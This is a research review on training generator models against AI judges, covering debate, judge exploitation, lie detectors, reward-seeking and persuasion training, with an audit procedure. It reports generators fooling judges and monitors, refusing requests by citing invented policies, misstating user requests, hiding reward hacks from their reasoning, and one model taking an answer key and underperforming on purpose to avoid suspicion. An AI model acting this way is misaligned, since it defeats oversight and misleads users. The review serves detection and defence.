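In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), people gained more from debate than most models did. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned a true statement and the other a false one, debated little-known scientific and technical subjects such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The participants were not experts, and about half held a false belief about the subject. They chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

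| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But that group started 10 points higher than the debate group, so their final scores differ by only about 9 points.

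After the debate, every commercial model was still more accurate than people, probably because the facts were already in the models' training data. That left the debate less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the large gains for Khan and colleagues' model judges.

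Carro and colleagues created judges that started out wrong by instructing some models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. The researchers told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but change its mind for good reasons, so the results partly reflect how each model handled that conflict.

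*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more favourable results for model judges. On claims about Covid-19 and climate change, debate was more robust than consultancy, especially for a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. But in consultancy the judge may hear only a persuasive case for the wrong answer, so outperforming it is easier than improving on the judge's initial judgement.

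Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When groups of people voted and the votes of more confident members counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies gained little from voting, and making them reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussing the debate raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges from five models from 58 to 64 percent, although these judges also had different personas, which may have contributed.

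### Settings for a debate training run

Before training, a developer should run a few hundred debates on problems with known answers and test Elasky and colleagues' two conditions. If the critic can't recognise errors better than the judge, or the judge just repeats the critic, changing the judge or critic is more worthwhile than a long training run. The problems should also be hard enough that the generator often fails, so the critic has real errors to find.

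The judge should reason before it votes, and it should assess one solution at a time. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, the generator learnt to exploit it even faster. Averaging several votes gives a smoother reward, but votes from the same model will still tend to miss the same errors. A mixed panel of models voting independently may be worth trying, though nobody has yet trained debaters against one.

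A limit of about 100 words is a sensible starting point for critiques, with unlimited private reasoning. It is in the middle of the range that worked, and a 150-word limit led to more shouting. The developer should train the critic along with the generator, despite Arcadia Alignment's result, because a frozen critic can't respond to new tricks. Training both slows progress. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch to train the generator to solve problems.

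A judge that reasons well needs only one critique, but a rebuttal is worth adding for a weaker judge. Arcadia Alignment's gains on programming and puzzles fit this, since its judges had to answer in a single token without reasoning. The more elaborate prover-estimator game isn't ready for this use. Guan and Hou found that trained debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or gave it no useful information.

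The set of training problems should be large. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the generator's gains carried over less well to new ones. They suspect that a generator can learn to fool the judge from relatively few examples, because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems while mathematical skill is more specific.

For text such as grant abstracts, the debaters and the judge also need something to check claims against. A developer could give both debaters the applicant's laboratory records and have a program verify every quotation, as Khan and colleagues did with stories. The same program could catch a critic that invents quotations from the abstract. Nobody has yet tested debate training on this kind of writing, where the judge can't work out the answer for itself.

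## How to tell that the generator is exploiting its judge

The judge's scores can rise during training because the generator's answers are improving or because the generator is finding wrong answers that the judge accepts. To distinguish between the two, a developer needs a measurement that doesn't come from the judge.

### How a fairly good judge can reward falsehoods

Suppose a generator gives true answers, clumsy falsehoods and polished falsehoods. The judge passes 90 percent of the true answers, 10 percent of the clumsy falsehoods and 80 percent of the polished ones. The reward $r$ for each kind of answer is its pass rate, and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.2$.

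The penalised objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, no shift of probability from one answer to another can raise it, so $r(y) - \beta\log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\right)$ must be the same for every answer $y$. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting share of true answers by $e^{4.5}$ (about 90), the share of polished falsehoods by $e^{4}$ (about 55), and the share of clumsy falsehoods by $e^{0.5}$ (about 1.6). Rescaling then makes the shares add up to 100 percent.

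| Subject | True | Clumsy | Polished | Judge's pass rate | Both wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 57% | 12% |
| Easy, after training | 88% | 1% | 11% | 88% | 9% |
| Hard, before training | 10% | 60% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Hard, after training | 34% | 4% | 62% | 81% | 50% |

Training does roughly what the developer wanted in the easy subject, but in the hard one most answers end up as polished falsehoods. These falsehoods started out three times as common as true answers, and the judge's slight preference for truth multiplies the odds of a true answer by only 1.65.

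The judge's false positive rate rises during training from 24 to 72 percent in the easy subject and from 33 to 76 percent in the hard one, even though the judge doesn't change. This happens because training removes only the wrong answers that the judge catches. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the judge's reliability afterwards.

The example also shows why a KL penalty can help in one experiment and not in another. Cutting $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the share of true answers in the hard subject to 71 percent, because the judge scores them highest. But if polished falsehoods passed 95 percent of the time, the same cut would lower that share from 20 to 11 percent.

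### A check that the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran an experiment that resembles the hard subject. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without a key. Zhou turned off its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and Zhou trained it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key that neither the generator nor the judge saw.

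The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching an answer key instead. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's pass rate stayed in line with it. The inflation therefore came from using the judge as the reward.

But the judge already accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before training, when the gap between pass rate and accuracy was more than two thirds of its final size.

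Zhou breaks that gap down into the judge's two kinds of error. With $p$ for the pass rate, $a$ for accuracy, $f$ for the false positive rate and $m$ for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects,

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1 - a$$

The final gap was 0.735, which is 93 percent of the 0.791 limit calculated from the starting accuracy of 0.209. The gap could hardly have exceeded that limit, since a judge can't accept more wrong answers than there are. The limit is more useful for estimating how far a generator could exploit its judge. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap reached only 0.086, because there were far fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, though it still accepted 54 percent of them.

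Adding judges from other developers didn't solve the problem. Zhou used a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. Before training, the panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers. After training, it accepted 55 percent in one run and 65 percent on average over three runs. A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If these three had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 497 of the wrong answers in the first run, but they accepted 581.

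Training directly on the panel's verdict raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

The outcome can also vary between runs with the same settings. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed clear exploitation and two showed none. Answer length is not a dependable warning sign either. Exploitation made the Gemma model's answers longer, but the wrong answers that got past the Qwen judge became shorter.

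### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject the generator's when in doubt had left the false positive rate at 0.719. The remedy cut it to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the generator's answer.

Comparing a judge's false positive rate with its own error rate can show whether it is working independently. A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Here the error rate was about 7 percent and the false positive rate was 72 percent, which means that the answers the judge was shown were influencing its verdicts.

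Zhou also used the judge's independent answer as the training reward, hiding the generator's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented exploitation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, having the judge answer first reduced the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong. If a judge is right 93 percent of the time, its answers could nearly be used as an answer key. The method helps least when the generator knows more than the judge, which is when developers most need help. It also requires answers that can be checked by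 exact match, which rules out most prose.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that saw the generator's answer had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the model that solved the problem without seeing that answer could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

### When the second judge is fooled too

A common safeguard is to have a second judge score the generator's outputs without contributing to the reward. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found a case where it failed. Their second judge was gpt-oss-120b, the larger model whose scores the training judges had learnt to copy.

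When the training judge scored without reasoning, falling scores from gpt-oss-120b showed that the generator was exploiting the training judge. Larger training judges delayed the fall in scores, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues discovered why only by reading about a hundred outputs. The best-scoring generator was consistently refusing requests by citing policies it had invented. They rewrote the second judge's instructions to warn it about this trick, but it still didn't detect it.

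The second judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably failed to detect the exploitation because it had helped to train the first. The reasoning judges had learnt from its written reasoning as well as its scores, and may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without its written reasoning, generators still exploited them, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, which revealed the exploitation.

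Liu and colleagues trained another generator on a judge that compared pairs of answers, and its tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. With GPT-4.1 judging, the generator scored 90.8 percent on a benchmark's creative-writing prompts and 86.2 percent on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 and 86.8. It earned these scores partly by misstating what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the made-up requirements as real. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share some weaknesses. Generators built on two other base models did less well on the benchmark, which suggests that such tricks don't always transfer.

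Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted this. A non-reasoning judge given scoring guidelines from gpt-oss-120b agreed with that model slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897 against 0.893). Yet gpt-oss-120b caught the generators trained with the non-reasoning judge but not those trained with the reasoning judge.

### Rewards that include a detector

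A lie detector is a judge with a narrower job, and a generator can exploit it in the same way. Suppose that the detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment catches a share $t$ of lies and the generator can't predict which ones. With 2 points for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one, lying earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A lie's expected reward is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies, so above that rate the generator should have learnt to tell the truth. But under GRPO, most responses were lies whenever the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies. The generator had learnt to word its lies so that they escaped detection. It could evade the detector only through wording, because the detector read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which the generator couldn't alter.

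A more sensitive detector greatly reduced lying. Lies made up 93 percent of the trained generator's responses when the detector caught 57 percent of lies, but only 8 percent when it caught 95 percent. Greater sensitivity also produces more false alarms, but the increase was small in this case. Raising detection from about 68 to 91 percent increased the share of honest responses flagged from 0.1 to 1 percent.

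The KL penalty mattered most for the less sensitive detector. With a weak penalty, about 90 percent of responses were undetected lies, and a stronger penalty reduced lying towards zero. This fits the earlier example, since an undetected lie scored higher than the truth here. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying, presumably because it reproduced the detector's mistakes more closely.

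Nearly all of the deceptive generators' responses scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful ones. A developer who looked only at how often the detector flagged a response would have missed this. With the weakest KL penalty, the responses also followed a single stock template, which anyone reading a few of them would have noticed.

A penalty can also affect the reasoning that developers rely on to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The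 share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number that went unmentioned increased about fourfold.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The lesson for training a generator against a bullshit judge is to score only the final answer and keep the reasoning as evidence.

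### Generators that learn to please their grader

So far the generator has exploited specific weaknesses in one judge. It may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Such a generator could behave well under any audit it recognised and badly elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is following its grader by training two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents about how its answers would be graded. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who valued honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second, the model is following the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have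 been simpler, but some models recognised that as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
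|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it would have scored higher in an audit that visibly rewarded honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have affected the model in other ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break promises less often.

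Reading the model's reasoning would have caught only some of its attempts to please the grader. In tests for this behaviour, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits such as reward-seeking spread in training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. Rotating the judges may therefore stop a generator from exploiting one judge's quirks but encourage it to learn what judges in general reward. Nobody has yet tested this trade-off for judges of bullshit.

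### An audit procedure

An audit needs known answers, regular measurements and a stopping rule set in advance. These steps combine the checks that worked in the experiments above. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions to adapt.

1. **Set aside two sets of about 1,000 questions with known answers.** They should resemble the training tasks, and the generator must not be able to reach the answers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos got hold of an answer key without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution so that its score wouldn't look suspicious. Use one set throughout training and save the other for a single final measurement, because picking the best of many checkpoints makes the first set's results look too good.

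2. **Test the judge on the generator's own answers before training.** Work out what share of all answers are both wrong and accepted. Zhou found that this number ranked settings by how badly training would go. Then have the generator write 16 answers to each question and keep the judge's favourite. On Zhou's programming tasks, this raised the share of correct programs only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth grew from 0.20 to 0.59. A judge that does this badly at selecting answers is unlikely to do better as a training reward.

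3. **Measure the judge's errors at regular intervals.** Record the pass rate, the accuracy, the false positive rate and the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Count "I don't know" separately, or an honest admission will look like a wrong answer. Keep the full distribution of the judge's scores as well as its verdicts, since that is where Cundy and Gleave's deceptive generators showed up.

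4. **Score the same answers with an unrelated judge.** It should come from a different developer and have had no part in training the first judge. Where the questions allow it, make this judge answer first. If its scores fall while the training judge's rise, something has gone wrong. If both rise, the generator may still be fooling both.

5. **Have people read the outputs.** If a trick appears in 5 percent of outputs, 60 chosen at random give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A trick that appears in 1 percent takes about 300. Readers should also look at the highest-scoring outputs and at new samples after any sudden jump in the scores. They should look for repetition across outputs as well as faults within each one. A single abstract about microplastics and oysters might pass, but ten in a row would not, and nor would the invented judge's comments that appeared in Google DeepMind's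 debate experiment. Persuasive text can mislead people too, so readers need the answers and enough time to check them.

6. **Stop when the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted rises.** A reasonable trigger is two checks in a row at least 3 points above the lowest value so far. With 1,000 questions, a share near 12 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points. Stop as well if readers find a repeated trick that wins the judge's approval without improving the answers. Then return to a checkpoint from before the problem began, repair the judge, and continue from there.

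In the invented example, the false positive rate rises sharply in both subjects, so a rule that stops training when it rises would have stopped the successful run as well. A rule based on falling accuracy would have missed the problem in the hard subject, where accuracy more than tripled. The share of answers that are both wrong and accepted by the judge falls from 12 to 9 percent in the easy subject and rises from 30 to 50 percent in the hard one. A developer who cared only about accuracy might still want to continue with the hard subject, but one who wanted less bullshit would stop.

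A clean result applies only to the run that produced it. Two of Zhou's five Gemma runs would have passed this audit, but the other three would have failed it with the same settings.

Grant abstracts have no answer key, but one could audit a generator of them by giving it fictional laboratory records and counting the results in each abstract that don't appear in those records. The audit prompts have to look like training prompts, because a generator that can distinguish them may invent results only when nobody seems to have the records.

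## Whether the training makes false text more persuasive to people

Training a generator against a bullshit detector for thousands of steps may teach it to be honest, or to write falsehoods that neither the detector nor a person can catch. In the second case, the developer has unintentionally built a tool that can be used for propaganda.

Training could make false text more persuasive to people if the judge shares their weaknesses, because text that fools the judge would then also fool readers. The training may also deliberately teach a model to deceive, as a prover-verifier game does with its sneaky role. Or someone may keep the training loop but reward persuasion instead of honesty.

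### Judges with the same blind spots as people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models with 7 billion parameters on rewards meant to imitate human judgement. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a model that predicted people's verdicts, either on this task or on ordinary chat answers. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually tested a program on only two or three simple inputs.

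People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers people accepted | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
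|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

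Both versions of the passage model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more relevant and consistent. One wrong answer came with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which it often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

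As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for correct answers, checked against the answer key and all the tests. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were mainly responsible for the earlier rise.

### What a re-run of the experiment found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found two serious problems in the code for the passage task. The code never gave the reward model the passage, and it gave the generator only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged 5,000. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, this excerpt wasn't enough to determine the answer. Because the generator usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it against the passage, training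 could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

They repeated the version with general chat preferences, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they went back to shortening the generator's passages and hiding them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why the exploitation stopped.

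The re-run covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The same issue was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is a reasonable point about hurried reviewers, but the evaluators in their study could consult the passage.

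The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about training with a well-informed judge. They are more relevant to judges without access to the evidence, such as the discriminator that was given only a title and an abstract while its generator learnt to invent findings for grant proposals.

### Training a deceiver on purpose

In Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game, the same model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so anyone who gets its weights and works out the sneaky prompt could also use it to deceive people. The only evidence of how well it deceives people comes from the small pilot with contractors.

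A detector may recognise a deliberate deceiver more easily than a model that has drifted into misleading people. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a classifier like Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe separated the model's good and bad programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 on a scale where guessing scores 50. On Wen and colleagues' own model, which had drifted into misleading people, even the best probe did little better than guessing.

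One possible reason is that the sleeper agent was in effect lying, while the other model was bullshitting. If nothing inside a model represents that its program is wrong, a probe has nothing to detect. A developer who tests a detector only on the sneaky role may therefore overestimate how well it will work on the generator's ordinary mistakes.

### Replacing honesty with persuasion as the reward

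The largest test of persuasion training is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

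Their most effective training method trained only a judge, a version of GPT-4o that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

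The table shows how this and other changes affected persuasion and accuracy. A language model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the persuasion judge (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
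| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the number of claims persuaded people, rather than the falsehoods among them. Models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

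The instruction to make things up is a weak test, though, because it increased false claims only slightly. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that errors are mostly a by-product, a critic that checks claims could remove many of them without making the text much less persuasive, but it would not prevent a one-sided selection of true claims.

A propagandist would probably find the data hardest to copy, since the judge was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. A simulated audience would remove the need for those conversations.

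### Competing for customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who each read two versions and chose one. Training made the models more likely to write the version that most characters preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

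The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but another model, GPT-4o, found more problems in the models' texts after training. The gains in the table show how many percentage points above 50 percent the trained model's win rate was against its original version, so 6.3 means it won 56.3 percent of the time.

| Task | Reported gain | Reported increase in problems | Share of texts with the problem, before → after |
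|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 | Misrepresentation up 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9 | Disinformation up 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9 | Populist rhetoric up 12.5% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5 | Disinformation up 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5 | Encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% | 1.60% → 1.86% |

These headline figures look worse than the underlying shares. The rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. The sales and election rows also combine the gain from one training run with the problems from another. For example, the Qwen3 run that produced 22.3 percent more election disinformation gained only 2.4 points. Only the social-media figures come from a single run, but the second model, Llama, saw its share of posts with disinformation fall from 7.78 to 5.53 percent under the same training method.

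El and Zou also tested one set of sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. So the gain with simulated customers carried over to real people, at least when they said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Lies probably explain little of this preference, because if 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product and people always preferred those, that would add only 1.3 points to an even split.

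Some of the falsehoods were small enough for a reader to miss. One pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the news article reported at least 78. A critic with access to the source could catch both, but the simulated audience had no reason to penalise either.

### Which kind of training adds persuasion

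Studies disagree about which stage of training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions and measured how their opinions changed. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose tendency to refuse requests had mostly been removed. They trained it on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

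Adding the persuasive arguments increased opinion change by about three quarters compared with the conspiracy-trained model, a modest effect given how much people varied. The final stage, a form of preference optimisation, had no measurable further effect. In contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable gain from imitating persuasive conversations, but a clear gain from using a judge that predicted persuasion.

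The models' starting points may explain part of this conflict. A model just trained on conspiracy pages may have had to learn how to write a short argument, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models were already competent at conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also built their preference pairs from the same arguments they had used in the previous stage, so the model had little new to learn from them. The model wasn't scored on new arguments it wrote, as a generator in an adversarial loop is, so the result is weak evidence about such a loop.

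There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their plan in advance, and they measured participants' opinions only immediately after reading. GPT-4's personalised arguments did no better than a neutral text, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments a single message from GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 7 points.

The model still refused some requests to be persuasive, but training it on conspiracy pages overcame those refusals. So a developer who releases a generator's weights can't count on refusals to stop someone from retraining it for another purpose.

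### Assistants that are always wrong

Whether readers notice an unreliable source matters as much as how persuasive a single text is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The prompt specified which answer the model should defend and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, to test how much they still relied on it.

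| Final question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

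Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to students' trust. Trust started high, didn't grow when the assistant performed well, and fell only when students learnt that they had been misled. Even then, they were poor at telling whether the assistant had made honest mistakes or had instructions to deceive them.

However, the students could partly tell when the assistant was wrong on questions they had felt confident about. In their first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84 percent of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, which is where they are easiest to mislead.

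The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in other settings, because many students would have switched answers on the uncertain questions by chance, and the conversations were about puzzles rather than politics or health. The model was instructed to persuade but not trained to, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training would raise these rates. It does show that readers' own judgement gives them little protection against an assistant that is already fluent.

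### How much a persuasion test can tell

A model can rank high for persuasiveness on one test and low on another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0 among the five models tested through their developers' interfaces, which included the most capable ones.

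Part of the disagreement comes from confusing ability with willingness. In one test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 percent of its answers. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. A model may therefore score low on such a test because it refuses to argue for false claims, even if it is persuasive when it does. If someone trains it to stop refusing, only its ability will limit how well it persuades.

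These tests used a language model as the audience, so they may not predict what persuades people. Studies with people have limits too. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations averaged nine minutes, and it is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long. The effect of a GPT-4o conversation also faded from about 10 points to about 4 after a month. Four points is a lot for a single conversation, but an experiment can't show what people would hear from friends and opponents afterwards.

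The training loop can also produce a detector or critic that helps readers. The students needed quick feedback, and such a tool could give them some of it. Carro and colleagues' debates similarly improved people's judgements by letting them hear objections to a false claim.

But the students' feedback was always correct, and a detector's wouldn't be. In the invented example of a hard subject from the discussion of reward hacking, about 62 percent of the answers that passed the judge after training were wrong. Labeling those answers as having passed would give readers false reassurance about most of them. Readers should have a detector that the generator never trained against, and it should show its evidence so that they can check its objections instead of trusting a verdict.

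### What to test on people before release

The central test is whether training has changed people's ability to tell true answers from false ones. A developer can take questions with known answers and show people correct and wrong answers that the generator wrote before and after its training. Each person should see a question only once and shouldn't know which version of the generator wrote the answer.

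Suppose that people accept 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones before training. If they accept 80 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones afterwards, the text has become more convincing without becoming easier to judge. If they accept 80 percent and 40 percent, the training has helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones. An overall approval rating would rise in both cases.

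Detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of wrong answers that people accept takes about 400 judgements of wrong answers per model version, and more if each person judges several. The comparison should use questions that both versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Where an answer key exists, a third version trained only on correctness would show whether the judge caused the change.

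The conditions should include the ones in which people will actually use the model:

- Some readers should have the sources and plenty of time, and others neither. If only the hurried readers do worse after training, better access to the evidence may be enough to protect people.
- A chatbot needs a test with conversations, because Jones and colleagues' assistants persuaded 42 percent of students in conversation and 17 percent with a bare recommendation. Several conversations in a row, without feedback, would show whether people notice a bad record.
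- Opinions need a second measurement about a month later.
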